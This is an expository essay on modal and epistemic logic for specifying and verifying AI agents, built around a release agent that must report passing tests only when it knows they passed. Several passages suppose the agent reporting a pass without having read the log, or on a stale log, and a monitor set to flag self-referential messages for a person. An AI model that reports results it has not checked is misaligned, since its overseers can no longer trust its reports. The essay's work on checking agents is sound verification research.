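# Does, says, knows: modal logic for checking the behaviour of AI agents

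## Agents, actions and propositions: the language and what it is used to check

Modal logic is the logic of expressions that qualify a whole sentence, such as "necessarily", "it ought to be that" or "Ann knows that". It began as a philosophical study of necessity and possibility, and since the 1970s computer scientists have also used it to state how programs should behave and to compute whether they do. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modal Logic* puts most current uses of modal logic under two headings, information and action. A software agent, a program that chooses and carries out the steps of a task by itself, falls under both because the people who run it want to find out what it did and what it knew at the time.

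Take an agent whose job is to release new versions of a program. It can deploy the program, open the log that holds the test results, and send the team a report. Its operators give it a rule:

> The release agent may report that the tests passed only if it knows that they did.

This sentence contains three kinds of thing: the release agent is an agent; reporting is an action, which somebody performs at some time; and "the tests passed" is a proposition, which is true or false. Mixing these up produces nonsense rather than a falsehood, because nobody can perform "the tests passed", and "deploy" is neither true nor false. Reporting is awkward because it is an action that contains a proposition. The modal words are "may" and "knows", and the logic uses each to form a new proposition from an existing one.

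### The grammar

A formal language specifies which of these combinations make sense. The one below is written in the notation computer scientists use for the syntax of programming languages. The sign "::=" means "may be any of the following", and the bar separates the options.

φ ::= atom | ¬φ | (φ ∧ φ) | (φ → φ) | do(a, α) | say(a, φ) | K_a φ | B_a φ | O φ

An atom is a proposition that the language does not break into parts. Two are enough for the release agent: p for "the tests passed" and r for "the agent has read the test log". The next three options are "not", "and" and "if … then". do(a, α) means that agent a performs an action of type α, and say(a, φ) means that a utters or sends a message with the content φ, whether or not φ is true and whether or not a believes it. K_a φ means that a knows that φ, B_a φ means that a believes that φ, and O φ means that φ is obligatory. The part with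 K_a and B_a is the standard language of epistemic logic, the logic of knowledge and belief, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) builds up clause by clause.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modal Logic* defines permission and prohibition in terms of O. P φ, "it is permitted that φ", is short for ¬O¬φ, and F φ, "it is forbidden that φ", is short for O¬φ. Similarly, φ ∨ ψ, "φ or ψ", is short for ¬(¬φ ∧ ¬ψ).

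Each place in a formula takes one kind of thing. The letter a stands for an agent and α for the name of an action, such as *deploy*, while φ stands for a formula. That settles what is well formed:

| Expression | Well formed? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| K_a do(b, deploy) | yes | a knows that b deploys |
| do(a, K_b p) | no | K_b p is a proposition, and "do" takes the name of an action |
| say(a, K_b p) | yes | a says that b knows that the tests passed |
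| O deploy | no | O takes a formula; O do(a, deploy) is correct |
| do(a, say(a, p)) | no | say(a, p) is already the proposition that a says something |

English distinguishes actions from propositions less strictly than the formal language does. "See to it that Bob knows the tests passed" is phrased like an instruction to perform an action but specifies only a result, and logicians of agency have a separate operator for it. The formal language also treats "knows" and "says" as operators on sentences, although some logicians prefer predicates that apply to names of sentences. This choice affects both what the language can express and which paradoxes arise in it.

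The choice of atoms also limits what a check can find. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on epistemic logic points out that the standard approach fixes all the atoms at the outset and assumes that they exhaust what there is to know. Suppose the log belongs to last week's version of the program. If the only atoms are p and r, no formula can express this, so someone must think to add an atom for it before any check can reveal it.

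### States, and what an agent can tell apart

A truth table is enough to evaluate a compound such as p ∧ r, because its truth depends only on the truth of p and of r. With a modal operator, the truth of the parts is not enough. "Dogs are dogs" and "Dogs are pets", an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, are both true, but only the first is necessarily true. Similarly, p may be true whether or not the release agent knows it. Evaluating K_a p therefore means looking beyond the actual facts to other ways things might have been. The Finnish philosopher Jaakko Hintikka worked out such an account of knowledge in 1962, in which an agent knows that φ if φ is true in every situation compatible with what the agent knows.

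The structure that makes this exact is a possible-worlds model, or Kripke model, after the logician Saul Kripke. In the definition by van Ditmarsch, Halpern and colleagues (2015), in *An Introduction to Logics of Knowledge and Belief*, it has three parts:

- a non-empty set of states;
- for each modal operator, an accessibility relation, which for every state s picks out the states that count when one evaluates that operator at s;
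- a valuation, which lists the atoms true at each state.

A "world" in a modal model is a state. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the worlds may be stages of a process, states of information or just points in a graph, with the relation as the arrows between them.

Truth is always truth at a state. An atom is true at s if the valuation lists it there. ¬φ is true at s if φ is not, φ ∧ ψ is true if both parts are, and φ → ψ is true unless φ is true and ψ false. The new clauses concern the box, □, and the diamond, ◇:

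- □φ is true at s if φ is true at *every* state accessible from s;
- ◇φ is true at s if φ is true at *at least one* state accessible from s.

The box and the diamond can each be defined from the other, since ◇φ is equivalent to ¬□¬φ. K_a, B_a and O are all boxes, but each uses a different relation. For K_a, the accessible states are those the agent cannot rule out. For O, they are acceptable versions of the present state, in which everyone does what they ought. The diamond for O is P, and the diamond for K_a means that φ may be true, for all a knows. The truth of do(a, α) and say(a, φ) at a state does not depend on any other state, and the simplest treatment is to have the valuation make them true, like atoms, at the states where the event takes place.

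With two atoms there are four combinations, so the release agent gets four states:

| State | Tests | Log | States the agent cannot rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | passed | read | s1 |
| s2 | failed | read | s2 |
| s3 | passed | unread | s3, s4 |
| s4 | failed | unread | s3, s4 |

The agent can tell all the states apart except the two unread ones, s3 and s4. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a close parallel in which Zoe can hear whether there is a hen in the yard but cannot detect a dog. Zoe's four states fall into two pairs, and she is ignorant about the dog in all of them. The release agent is ignorant only in s3 and s4, because one of its two atoms is about its own access to information.

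At s1 the formula K_a p is true, because the only state the agent considers possible is s1 itself, and the tests passed there. The tests also passed at s3, but K_a p is false there because the agent cannot rule out s4. At s3 the agent does know p ∨ ¬p, but this holds in every state and so gives no information about the tests. The formula for the agent knowing *whether* the tests passed is K_a p ∨ K_a ¬p, which is true at s1 and s2 and false at s3 and s4. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues set these formulas side by side at the start of their chapter, and the difference between them will matter below for the definition of a test.

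The table depends on assumptions that no logic supplies: the log is correct, an agent that has read it has understood it, and the agent never confuses a read state with an unread one. Because of the last assumption, the agent knows even at s3 that it has not read the log. An agent built on a language model might lose the record of having opened the file, and a correct model of that agent would then need more arrows, such as one from s1 to s3. The arrows here come from a short story about a log. Interpreted systems, a more systematic method, derive them from each agent's local state.

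### Five principles and a rule

Some formulas are true at every state of every model. Others are true at every state only if the model's accessibility relation has a certain property, and which of these a logician accepts depends on what the box means. The readings here take the box to express knowledge.

| Name | In symbols | In words | Property of the relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| K | □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ) | An agent that knows that φ implies ψ, and knows φ, knows ψ | none; true in every model |
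| T | □φ → φ | What an agent knows is true | reflexive: every state is accessible from itself |
| D | □φ → ◇φ | An agent never knows both φ and ¬φ | serial: from every state at least one state is accessible |
| 4 | □φ → □□φ | An agent that knows φ knows that it knows φ | transitive: if t is accessible from s, and u from t, then u is accessible from s |
| 5 | ¬□φ → □¬□φ | An agent that does not know φ knows that it does not | Euclidean: if t and u are both accessible from s, then u is accessible from t |
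| Necessitation | from φ, infer □φ | An agent knows every logical truth | none; holds in every class of models |

(The letter K has two jobs here. As the name of the principle it honours Kripke, and as an operator it abbreviates "knows".)

Necessitation is the rule that one may infer □φ if φ is a theorem. It applies to "the tests passed or they did not", but not to "the tests passed", which isn't a theorem. The rule is easy to misread as the formula φ → □φ, which would make the agent know everything that is true.

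The formulas in the table follow from the shapes they are matched with. For T, suppose □φ is true at s. Then φ is true at every state accessible from s, which includes s itself if the relation is reflexive. For 4, suppose □φ is true at s, and let u be any state two steps from s along the arrows. Transitivity makes u accessible from s directly, so φ is true at u. Since this holds for every such u, □□φ is true at s. For 5, suppose the agent does not know φ at s. Then φ is false at some accessible state u. The Euclidean property makes u accessible from every state t that the agent considers possible at s, so the agent does not know φ at any such t either. D rules out states with no arrows leading out. At such a state, □φ would be true for every φ, because there would be no accessible state where φ is false, and the agent would know both p and ¬p.

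Logics of knowledge usually accept all of them, which gives the system S5. In its models accessibility is an equivalence relation, which sorts the states into groups so that the agent can tell one group from another but can't tell apart the states within a group. The release agent's relation is an example, with the groups {s1}, {s2} and {s3, s4}. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls S5's requirements for knowledge very stringent and treats this notion of knowledge as a starting point for explaining less extreme ones. Philosophers still argue over axiom 4. Together, K and necessitation also make every agent a perfect reasoner, although no real program reasons perfectly.

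Beliefs can be false, so the logic of belief drops T. The usual system, KD45, keeps K, D, 4 and 5. Suppose the release agent believes the tests passed until it has read the log. Its belief relation then leads from both s3 and s4 to s3, while s1 and s2 lead to themselves. At s4 the tests failed, but B_a p is true there because p is true at s3, the only state the relation leads to from s4. Every state has an arrow leading out of it, so the agent's beliefs are consistent. The relation is also transitive and Euclidean, but it is not reflexive, because s4 has no arrow to itself.

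The logic of obligation omits T for a different reason. If O φ → φ were a principle, every obligation would be met, and the logic could not describe an agent breaking a rule. The basic system for O therefore consists of K and D, where D now means that whatever is obligatory is permitted. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most logicians who work on obligation accept D, but some object that a person can have two conflicting obligations.

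### Verification and validation

Van Ditmarsch and colleagues define the model-checking problem as determining whether a given formula is true at a certain state of a given model. For finite models, a computer can always solve it. But a "yes" applies only to the formula that somebody wrote down. Engineers therefore distinguish verification, which is checking whether a system meets its stated requirement, from validation, which is checking whether the requirement captures what people needed.

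Kannan and Salado (2025), in *A Theory-driven Interpretation and Elaboration of Verification and Validation*, find the slogan too loose to reason with and replace it with definitions in epistemic logic. They treat verification and validation as ways of coming to know something. A verification activity is an event after which an engineer knows whether a piece of evidence is true. If e is the evidence and c is the criterion it bears on, then after the activity either K e or K ¬e holds, and in addition K e → B c and K ¬e → B ¬c, where K stands for what the engineer knows and B for what she believes. The definitions deliberately use belief rather than knowledge for the criterion. Suppose an engineer has gone through the records of two hundred runs and found that the release agent opened the log before every report of a pass. She *knows* that the agent did so in those runs, and on that basis she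 *believes* that it always does.

Validation activities have the same form as verification activities but need different evidence. The evidence for a verification criterion is about the system's own inputs and outputs, as the requirement specifies them, while the evidence for a validation criterion is about whether the system, working with the people and other systems around it, brings about what its stakeholders need.

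Kannan and Salado's formal work contains two slips, neither of which affects the basic idea. In explaining what a verification activity is, they write "knows whether e holds" as K(e ∨ ¬e), which is true even of an engineer who has never looked at the system. The definition of evidence that follows has the correct form, K e or K ¬e. They also reduce "after event v, φ holds" to a conditional with the bare event before the arrow, where their own grammar allows only a formula. This is the reverse of the mistake in do(a, K_b p), which puts a formula where an action belongs. They describe the clause as a simplification and point out that the full theory represents an event by how it changes the model.

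The definitions help determine when verification can also serve as validation, or the reverse. Kannan and Salado call a requirement sufficient for a need if believing that the system meets the requirement entails believing that it meets the need. They call it necessary if one cannot believe that the system meets the need without believing that it meets the requirement. If the requirement is sufficient, verifying the system also serves to validate it, because verification leads to belief that the system meets the requirement, which entails belief that it meets the need. If the requirement is necessary but not sufficient, a successful validation supports belief that the system meets the requirement, but verification leaves open whether it meets the need.

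Suppose the release agent's team needs never to act on a false report, and the requirement is that the agent opens the log before it reports a pass. If the log is the only source of test results, the requirement is plausibly necessary. It is not sufficient, because the agent can open the log and misread it, so two hundred runs that met the requirement would not show whether its reports were true. The rule that uses "knows" avoids this problem. By principle T, an agent that knows the tests passed is right about it, so an agent that follows the rule never reports a pass that did not happen. But the rule is harder to check, because an engineer can see in a record whether the agent opened a file but cannot see in the same way whether it knew something.

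All of this concerns belief, and an engineer may wrongly believe that a requirement is sufficient. Kannan and Salado also allow for a mistake in the written needs themselves. They call a system "proxy-valid" if the evidence supports the belief that it satisfies the needs as written, and "valid" only if its outcomes satisfy the stakeholders' actual goals. If the written needs miss one of those goals, a system can be proxy-valid and still fail. For example, a team that wants a working program, but writes down only that it wants truthful reports about the tests, may get an agent that truthfully reports every pass on a program whose tests do not cover the part that breaks.

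## Whether 'knows' and 'says' are predicates or operators

Both places in do(a, α) take names, so "do" is an ordinary predicate of first-order logic, the logic of "every" and "some", and behaves like "is older than". "Knows" and "says" are harder to place because a whole sentence follows them. Halbach (2020), in *Modal Predicates*, shows with "It is necessary that water is H2O" that English grammar allows two ways of dividing such a sentence. "The agent knows that the tests passed" also divides in two ways:

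- *The agent knows that / the tests passed.* "The agent knows that" is an operator. Like "not", it makes a sentence from another sentence. In symbols this is K_a p.
- *The agent knows / that the tests passed.* "Knows" is a predicate. It makes a sentence from two names, the agent's and the name of what the agent knows. In symbols this is Know(a, ⌜p⌝), where the corner quotes turn the sentence p into a name of that sentence.

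English usage doesn't settle which division is right. A person who fears that the release will fail is afraid of a failed release, not of a proposition. Philosophers have used examples like this to argue that a that-clause is not a name. Logicians mostly choose by what each form can express and whether it stays consistent.

### Substituting equals

In ordinary first-order logic, two names of the same thing are interchangeable. Suppose Bob has approved exactly one build of the program, build 412. If the release agent deployed build 412, then it deployed the build Bob approved, even if it doesn't know what Bob approved. But if the agent knows that build 412 passed its tests, it doesn't follow that the agent knows that the build Bob approved passed, because it may think that Bob approved build 409. The same is true of belief. In Halbach's example, Jana believes that the greatest sane logician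 was born in Poland but need not believe that the author of *The Concept of Truth* was born there, even if they are the same man.

With operators, the states the agent cannot rule out provide the explanation. In one of them, Bob approved build 409, which failed. "The build Bob approved" picks out a different build in that state than in the actual one, so K_a can hold for one sentence but not the other.

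If "knows" is a predicate, substitution appears to fail because Know(a, ⌜build 412 passed⌝) contains the name of a sentence. "Build 412 passed" and "the build Bob approved passed" are different sentences, so their names refer to different things and can't be exchanged. Lindström calls this the direct-discourse approach in *Possible Worlds Semantics and the Liar*. On this view, the failure of substitution is a surface feature of English, and equals are always interchangeable in the underlying logic.

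The problem returns, however, when a sentence has two names. *A genuinely untyped solution to the knower paradoxes* (Gorbow 2023) describes an agent that does not know which sentence a name stands for. Gorbow's example uses "0 = 0", but a message from Bob shows the same problem. Let s be "the sentence in Bob's last message", and suppose that sentence is "build 412 passed", which the agent knows. Then Know(a, s) is true by substituting equals. But if the agent has not opened the message, it doesn't know that s is true, and it doesn't know that it knows s. A rule about "the sentence in Bob's message" must therefore specify whether the agent has to recognise the sentence under that description.

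### Everything the agent says

Names of sentences are useful because one can generalise over them. With a predicate True for truth, and Tell(a, b, x) for "a tells b x", two natural requirements become single formulas:

- ∀x (Say(a, x) → True(x)): everything a says is true.
- ∀x (Know(a, x) → Tell(a, b, x)): a has told b all it knows.

A plain operator language has no formulas that quantify over what an agent knows or says. The variable x takes the place of a name, but K_a must be followed by a sentence, so "K_a x" is as ill-formed as "not Bob". One could write a schema, say(a, φ) → φ, and accept every instance of it. Halbach objects that a schema is an infinite list of sentences and that nobody knows how to negate one. "The agent said something false" would then have no translation. The objection matters less for an agent that can send only three different reports, because an engineer can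 write out all three cases. The engineer cannot do this for an agent that composes its own messages.

Another option is to add quantifiers over propositions. "Everything a says is true" becomes ∀P (say(a, P) → P), where P takes the place of a sentence, so no truth predicate is needed. On an account that Halbach traces to Kripke, P ranges over sets of states. The release agent's model has four states and therefore 2⁴ = 16 sets of states, so a computer can check the formula by trying all sixteen.

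Sets of states don't capture every difference in content, though. "The tests passed" and "the tests passed, and the log was read or it wasn't" are true in the same states, so an agent that said one would count as having said the other. Propositional quantifiers also range only over propositions. This makes "the agent knew every sentence in the report file" hard to write, because "in the report file" applies to strings of text and K_a does not. One would have to add a relation of *expressing* between strings and propositions. Halbach suspects that an operator language with enough of these additions can be translated into a predicate language and back, and shares its problems.

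Quantifying over propositions also has its own paradox, which Lindström (2003) credits to the philosopher David Kaplan. It starts from the plausible principle that any proposition could be the only one that somebody has in mind. For the release agent, this means that for each proposition there should be a state in which the agent says only that. Four states give sixteen propositions, one for each set of states, so most propositions have no such state. Adding states makes the shortfall worse, since n states give 2ⁿ propositions. Lindström notes that one can restate Kaplan's argument within the modal language as a version of the Liar paradox ("this sentence is false").

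Halbach also mentions a compromise, from his work with Philip Welch, that makes truth a predicate and leaves the other notions as operators. "The agent says only what it knows to be true" becomes ∀x (Say(a, x) → K_a True(x)). Here Say is a predicate too, which suits recorded messages because a message is a string.

The predicate form has two smaller drawbacks. First, it needs a rule for what counts as the same content. If an agent reports a pass in English on Monday and in French on Tuesday, it has uttered two sentences, and whether it has said one thing or two depends on that rule. Second, it complicates statements about particular objects, such as "of every build that shipped, the agent knows that it passed". With an operator this is ∀x (shipped(x) → K_a passed(x)). Inside corner quotes, however, the x is only a letter in the name of a formula, so the quantifier ∀x does not bind it. The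 usual repair is a function that builds, for each object, the sentence containing that object's own name. Gorbow's axioms use such a function for the names of agents.

### A sentence the agent cannot know

The serious problem with the predicate form is a contradiction that comes from a sentence referring to itself. Such sentences are hard to keep out of a language that has names for its own sentences. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 how to number all the formulas of a language and treat operations on formulas as arithmetic on their numbers. A theory with a modest amount of arithmetic therefore has names for its own sentences and can express how to build them.

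To build a self-referential sentence, let fill(F), for any formula F with a blank, be the sentence that results from writing F's own name in the blank. If F is "the agent does not know fill( _ )", then fill(F) is "the agent does not know fill(F)". Call this sentence δ. Since δ is fill(F), it is equivalent to "the agent does not know δ". Gödel's fixed-point lemma, also called the diagonal lemma, gives such a sentence for every formula with one blank.

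Two theorems use this construction against knowledge predicates. Both add a predicate Know for a single agent to Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. As Gorbow states it, the theorem of Kaplan and the logician Richard Montague from 1960 is that the result is inconsistent if it includes the following for all sentences φ and ψ:

- Know⌜φ⌝ → φ (what the agent knows is true);
- Know⌜Know⌜φ⌝ → φ⌝ (the agent knows that what it knows is true);
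- if arithmetic proves φ → ψ and the agent knows φ, then it knows ψ.

Montague's theorem of 1963 has only two premises:

- Know⌜φ⌝ → φ;
- necessitation: from a proof of φ, infer Know⌜φ⌝.

Grim (1988), in *Truth, Omniscience, and the Knower*, describes the 1960 result as a purified form of the surprise examination, the puzzle about a teacher who announces a test on a day the pupils will not expect. Logicians call it the paradox of the Knower. The contradiction from Montague's premises takes six lines:

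| Line | Formula | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | δ ↔ ¬Know⌜δ⌝ | construction of δ |
| 2 | Know⌜δ⌝ → δ | **truth of knowledge** |
| 3 | Know⌜δ⌝ → ¬Know⌜δ⌝ | from 1 and 2 |
| 4 | ¬Know⌜δ⌝ | from 3, since a claim that implies its own negation is false |
| 5 | δ | from 1 and 4 |
| 6 | Know⌜δ⌝ | **necessitation**, applied to line 5 |

Lines 4 and 6 contradict each other. Nothing is wrong up to line 5, where δ is a true sentence that the agent does not know, like many others. The contradiction arises at line 6 because the theory has proved δ, and the agent knows whatever the theory proves.

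Line 6 follows from Kaplan and Montague's premises without the full rule of necessitation. Lines 1 to 5 show that arithmetic proves "if Know⌜δ⌝ → δ, then δ". The agent knows that Know⌜δ⌝ → δ by their second premise, and therefore knows δ by their third. (Their own proof used a sentence equivalent to "the agent knows that this sentence is false".) Neither proof uses axiom 4 or 5, which concern the agent's knowledge of its own knowledge.

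The operator K_a satisfies the same principles in S5 without contradiction because the plain modal language cannot produce δ. The formula p ↔ ¬K_a p can be written, but it is an ordinary claim about the tests. In the release agent's model it is true only at s3, where the tests passed and the agent has not read the log, and the derivation needs an equivalence that holds at *every* state. *Strengthening Consistency Results in Modal Logic* (Alexander and Pedersen, 2023) adds such an equivalence as an axiom, p ↔ K¬p, which reads "this sentence is known to be false" and in which K is still an operator. If p were true, the agent would know ¬p, and p would be false. So p is false. By necessitation the agent knows that p is false, so the axiom makes p true, which is a contradiction.

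Montague concluded that if necessity is treated as a predicate, "virtually all of modal logic, even the weak system S1, must be sacrificed". According to Halbach, logicians had worked with both predicates and operators up to the 1960s. Operators then prevailed, partly because most logicians thought Montague's argument against predicates had succeeded, and partly because possible-worlds semantics had no counterpart for predicates.

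### Replies

**Restricting the predicate.** In 1986 the computer scientists Jim des Rivières and Hector Levesque kept the predicate but limited it to sentences that an operator could also apply to. Grim (1993), in *Operators in the Paradox of the Knower*, counts theirs among several systems in which a knowledge predicate avoids the paradox because it behaves enough like an operator. The limit is set by a translation, and Halbach gives a version of it. The translation leaves atoms, "not" and "if" unchanged and replaces each K_a φ with Know(a, ⌜φ*⌝), where φ* is the translation of φ. For example, K_a K_b p becomes Know(a, ⌜Know(b, ⌜p⌝)⌝). Each name in a translated formula stands for a shorter sentence, so no translated formula names itself, and δ is not among them. If "what the agent knows is true" covers only translated formulas, the derivation cannot use line 2.

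The restriction also affects harmless sentences. No formula in the plain operator language translates to "Everything Bob says is true", so even if we write that the agent knows this sentence, the restricted principle does not let us infer that the sentence is true.

Other philosophers, including Tyler Burge and C. Anthony Anderson, divide knowledge into levels. A predicate Know₁ applies to sentences about knowledge at level 0, Know₂ to sentences about level 1, and so on. Gorbow objects that the levels are hard to justify philosophically and rule out useful self-reference. His example is common knowledge. A group has common knowledge of φ if every member knows φ and knows *that the group has common knowledge of φ*. This definition refers to itself, and Gorbow can state it directly because his theory has no levels.

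**Making operators self-referential.** The AI researcher Donald Perlis argued in the 1980s that first-order treatments of knowledge and belief can be consistent, and that operators are no safer once their language has self-reference. Grim's paper proves a version of the second claim in detail. He adds quantifiers over propositions to a weak system of arithmetic, then uses sentences instead of numbers as codes for formulas, so that each formula has a "counter-formula" that stands for it. A further operator expresses the filling-in step that produced δ. Grim shows that this extended system is consistent if the arithmetic is.

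He then adds an operator Δ, which can be read as "it is in principle knowable that". Δ applies to counter-formulas, so it takes a sentence and yields a sentence, like any operator. The diagonal lemma now holds for Δ, and the paradox follows from three principles that seem harmless: what is knowable is true, some simple tautology is knowable, and anything deducible from something knowable is knowable. An ordinary operator, which applies to formulas directly instead of to their codes, remains consistent with the same principles in the same system.

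One could reply that Grim's operators are really predicates. He partly agrees, but points out that predicates and operators then can't be distinguished by whether they take names or sentences. On his account, consistency depends on how much the language can express about its own formulas.

**Possible worlds for predicates.** In *Montague's Theorem and Modal Logic*, Johannes Stern argues that Montague's theorem rules out the intuitive principles for modal predicates only under a further substantial assumption, which defenders of predicates need not accept. He also supplies the semantics that predicates had lacked. For a wide class of logics with several modal operators, he finds possible-worlds models in which the corresponding predicates satisfy, after translation, exactly the theorems of the operator logic. An engineer using such a logic can therefore switch from operators to predicates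 without gaining or losing any theorem of the original language.

**Using a truth predicate.** Gorbow's own theory, KT, lets "knows" apply to every sentence, including δ. It has several agents and keeps necessitation. To state that knowledge requires truth, it replaces the axiom Know⌜φ⌝ → φ with Know(a, x) → True(x), for every agent a and every sentence x. The predicate True obeys the natural rules for "not", "and", "every" and so on. One may infer True⌜φ⌝ from a proof of φ, and φ from a proof of True⌜φ⌝. But KT has no axiom making True⌜φ⌝ and φ equivalent for every φ, because the Liar would then make the theory inconsistent.

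Line 2 of the derivation then becomes Know(a, ⌜δ⌝) → True⌜δ⌝, and no general rule lets us infer δ from True⌜δ⌝. Since δ is equivalent to "a does not know δ", the axioms yield only that if a knows δ, then "a knows δ" is not true. This is strange but not contradictory. For ordinary sentences φ, such as those about builds and logs, True⌜φ⌝ and φ are still equivalent.

KT gives up some familiar principles. One is axiom 4, "what an agent knows, it knows that it knows", which makes the theory inconsistent if it is added for all sentences. Suppose the agent knows δ. By axiom 4 it knows that it knows δ, which is equivalent to knowing ¬δ. It therefore knows a contradiction, which would have to be true. That is impossible, so the agent does not know δ. But this proves δ, so by necessitation the agent does know δ. Gorbow's replacement, which is consistent with KT, is that whatever an agent knows *to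 be true*, it knows that it knows.

KT also has no model based on the ordinary whole numbers. Gorbow proves KT consistent by extending a method of Stern's, which starts with a suitable assignment of truths to each possible world and revises it repeatedly. Any finite set of KT's axioms holds in every world after enough revisions. Since a proof uses only finitely many axioms, no proof in KT leads to a contradiction.

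**Agents that don't know their knowledge is true.** Alexander and Pedersen consider keeping Kφ → φ and dropping K(Kφ → φ). What the agent knows is still true, but the agent doesn't know this about itself. They prove that the resulting theory is consistent even with their sentence p ↔ K¬p as an axiom. Dropping K(Kφ → φ) blocks line 6 of the six-line derivation. Line 5 depends on the truth of knowledge, which the agent no longer knows, so the agent cannot draw that line's conclusion itself. This approach gives up Kripke semantics, in which necessitation always holds. Alexander and Pedersen's models assign Kφ a truth value directly, as they would an atom, without using accessible states.

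### Choosing a specification language

The release agent's rule about reporting a pass explicitly states the one content it is about. Operators are enough for this rule and for any list of rules in which every content appears explicitly. They are also the better choice, because engineers can check such formulas by computer in a finite possible-worlds model. Grim's result gives a reason to be careful when extending the language. An engineer who adds both quantifiers over propositions and a way to code formulas needs a new proof of consistency, even if "knows" still looks like an operator.

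A rule such as "the agent says only what it knows" needs either predicates or quantifiers over propositions. If there are few states and differences of wording don't matter, quantifiers over propositions keep the possible-worlds model and the check remains finite. If the rule has to mention files, messages or quotations, predicates are more convenient. The restriction of des Rivières and Levesque then matters little as long as the messages are about builds and test results. Stern's models connect the predicates to the operator logic the engineer already uses.

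The restriction matters when an agent can write whatever it likes. An agent built on a language model can easily send the message "The agent does not know that this message is true." A rule that covers only translated formulas does not apply to this message, so a monitor should set it aside for a person to read. Alexander and Pedersen's weakened theory can be used to decide whether the agent broke the rule, if somebody adds an axiom stating that the message is equivalent to "the agent does not know this". By lines 1 to 5, the message is true and the agent does not know it, so the agent broke the rule by sending a true message. Gorbow's theory is the most suitable of these for *proving* things about agents that discuss their own and each other's knowledge without restriction, but it is a poor basis for model checking because an engineer would have no ordinary model of the whole theory to search.

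## Knows: what it takes for an agent to know a proposition

An agent knows that φ if φ is true in every state that it cannot tell from the actual one. The release agent therefore knows in s1 that the tests passed, but it does not know this in s3, where they also passed but it has not read the log. If it reported a pass in s3, the report would be true but would still break the rule, and a checker that only compared reports with test results would miss the breach. A definition of "knows" is therefore useful for the rule only if it implies that the agent does not know in s3 that the tests passed.

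The four-state example gave us a list of the states the agent confuses, but for a real program somebody has to justify that list. Sergot (2008), in *'Interpreted Systems' and Epistemic Logic*, reports a common complaint about modal logic in computing, that nobody can say which states of a computer a Kripke model corresponds to or what its accessibility relation stands for. Interpreted systems, which Joseph Halpern, Ronald Fagin, Yoram Moses and Moshe Vardi set out in their 1995 book *Reasoning about Knowledge*, provide this connection between the model and the computer.

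### Interpreted systems

An interpreted system starts from the parts of a computer system:

- Each agent i has a set L_i of **local states**. A local state is everything the agent has to go on at one moment, such as the values of its variables.
- The environment has its own set L_E, for whatever matters but belongs to no agent, such as messages in transit.
- A **global state** (l₁, …, lₙ, l_E) is a snapshot of the whole system, with one local state for each agent and one for the environment. G is the set of global states that can occur.
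- A **run** assigns a global state to each of the times 0, 1, 2, … and so describes one possible history.

As before, a valuation specifies which atoms are true in each global state. K_i φ is true at g if φ is true at every global state in G where agent i has the same local state as at g.

The release agent has three possible local states, *unread*, *read-pass* and *read-fail*, and the environment has two, *pass* and *fail*, which makes six combinations. If the log is correct, (read-pass, fail) and (read-fail, pass) cannot occur, and the remaining four are s1 to s4. Only s3 (unread, pass) and s4 (unread, fail) have the same local state, so the list of states the agent confuses follows from what it stores. In a run that begins at (unread, pass) and moves to (read-pass, pass), the agent comes to know p between time 0 and time 1.

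This definition suits verification because an engineer can determine K_i from what each component stores and which global states can occur, without a theory of the agent's mind. Sergot calls it a bird's-eye notion of knowledge, which outside observers attribute to the agent. The agent knows φ if its local state contains enough information to establish φ, whether or not the agent has done any reasoning.

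The method also handles knowledge about other agents' knowledge. In Sergot's main example, a sender transmits one bit to a receiver over a channel that may lose messages but never corrupts them. The sender repeats the bit until an acknowledgement arrives. Once the receiver has the bit, it sends acknowledgements forever. This protocol has six possible global states. When an acknowledgement has arrived, the sender knows that the receiver knows the bit. But the receiver does not know that the sender knows this, because the receiver's local state is the same whether or not the acknowledgement got through. Similarly, a release agent that reports to another program over such a channel knows that the program has the report only after an acknowledgement arrives.

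Rajaona, Boureanu and colleagues apply the same idea to program code in *Program Semantics and Verification Technique for AI-centred Programs*. Each variable carries a list of the agents that can observe it, and an agent cannot tell two states apart if every variable it observes has the same value in both. Two variables would be enough for the release agent: *result*, which it cannot observe, and *seen*, which it can observe and which takes the value none, pass or fail. Their language also lets programs test what an agent knows, so a programmer could write "if the agent knows that *result* is pass, report it; otherwise open the log".

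Anyone building such a model must decide how much the agent remembers. Rajaona and colleagues assume perfect recall. Whenever a variable changes, their semantics stores the old value in a new variable, so an agent never forgets a value it could observe. For systems whose agents share a clock, Sergot expresses this assumption as K_i X φ → X K_i φ, where X means "at the next moment". Suppose the release agent has read the log and knows that p will still be true at the next moment, but then loses the record and returns to the local state *unread*. Just before the loss, K_i X p is true but X K_i p is false, so this agent lacks perfect recall. The assumption makes sense in cryptography, where analysts want to know what an eavesdropper could work out from everything it has received. It would overstate what the release agent knows, because that agent can lose logs it has read.

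### Stale logs and false beliefs

So far the log has always been correct. Suppose instead that it may be left over from last week's version and that the agent does not check the date. The local state *read-pass* now also occurs in a global state where this week's tests failed, so K_a p is false even at s1.

The agent may still believe p. To model this, let its belief relation lead from every state with the local state *read-pass* to s1, where the log is current. B_a p is then true in all those states, including the one where the tests failed. Like the belief relation of the agent that assumed a pass before reading the log, this relation satisfies D but not T. The only difference here between "knows" and "believes" is that K_a covers every state that fits the agent's local state, while B_a leaves out those the agent disregards.

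In a third case, the log is last week's, but this week's tests happen to have passed too. The agent has a true belief and decent evidence for it, but is right by luck. The philosopher Edmund Gettier used cases like this in 1963 to argue against defining knowledge as justified true belief. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) retells one in which a man mistakes a dog for a sheep while a real sheep stands hidden in the same field. Under K_a the agent does not know, which is the answer most philosophers want.

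Under K_a, the agent also doesn't know when the log is current, so including one unlikely fault in the model removes the agent's knowledge in all the ordinary cases. An engineer can have the agent read the date, which splits *read-pass* into two local states, or leave stale logs out of the model. With the second choice, "the agent knows" is short for "the agent knows, provided the log is current", and someone should write that condition down.

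### Does an agent know what it knows?

Sharing a local state is an equivalence relation, so the introspection principles 4 and 5 hold in every interpreted system. If an agent knows a proposition, it knows that it knows it (4), and if it does not know a proposition, it knows that it does not (5).

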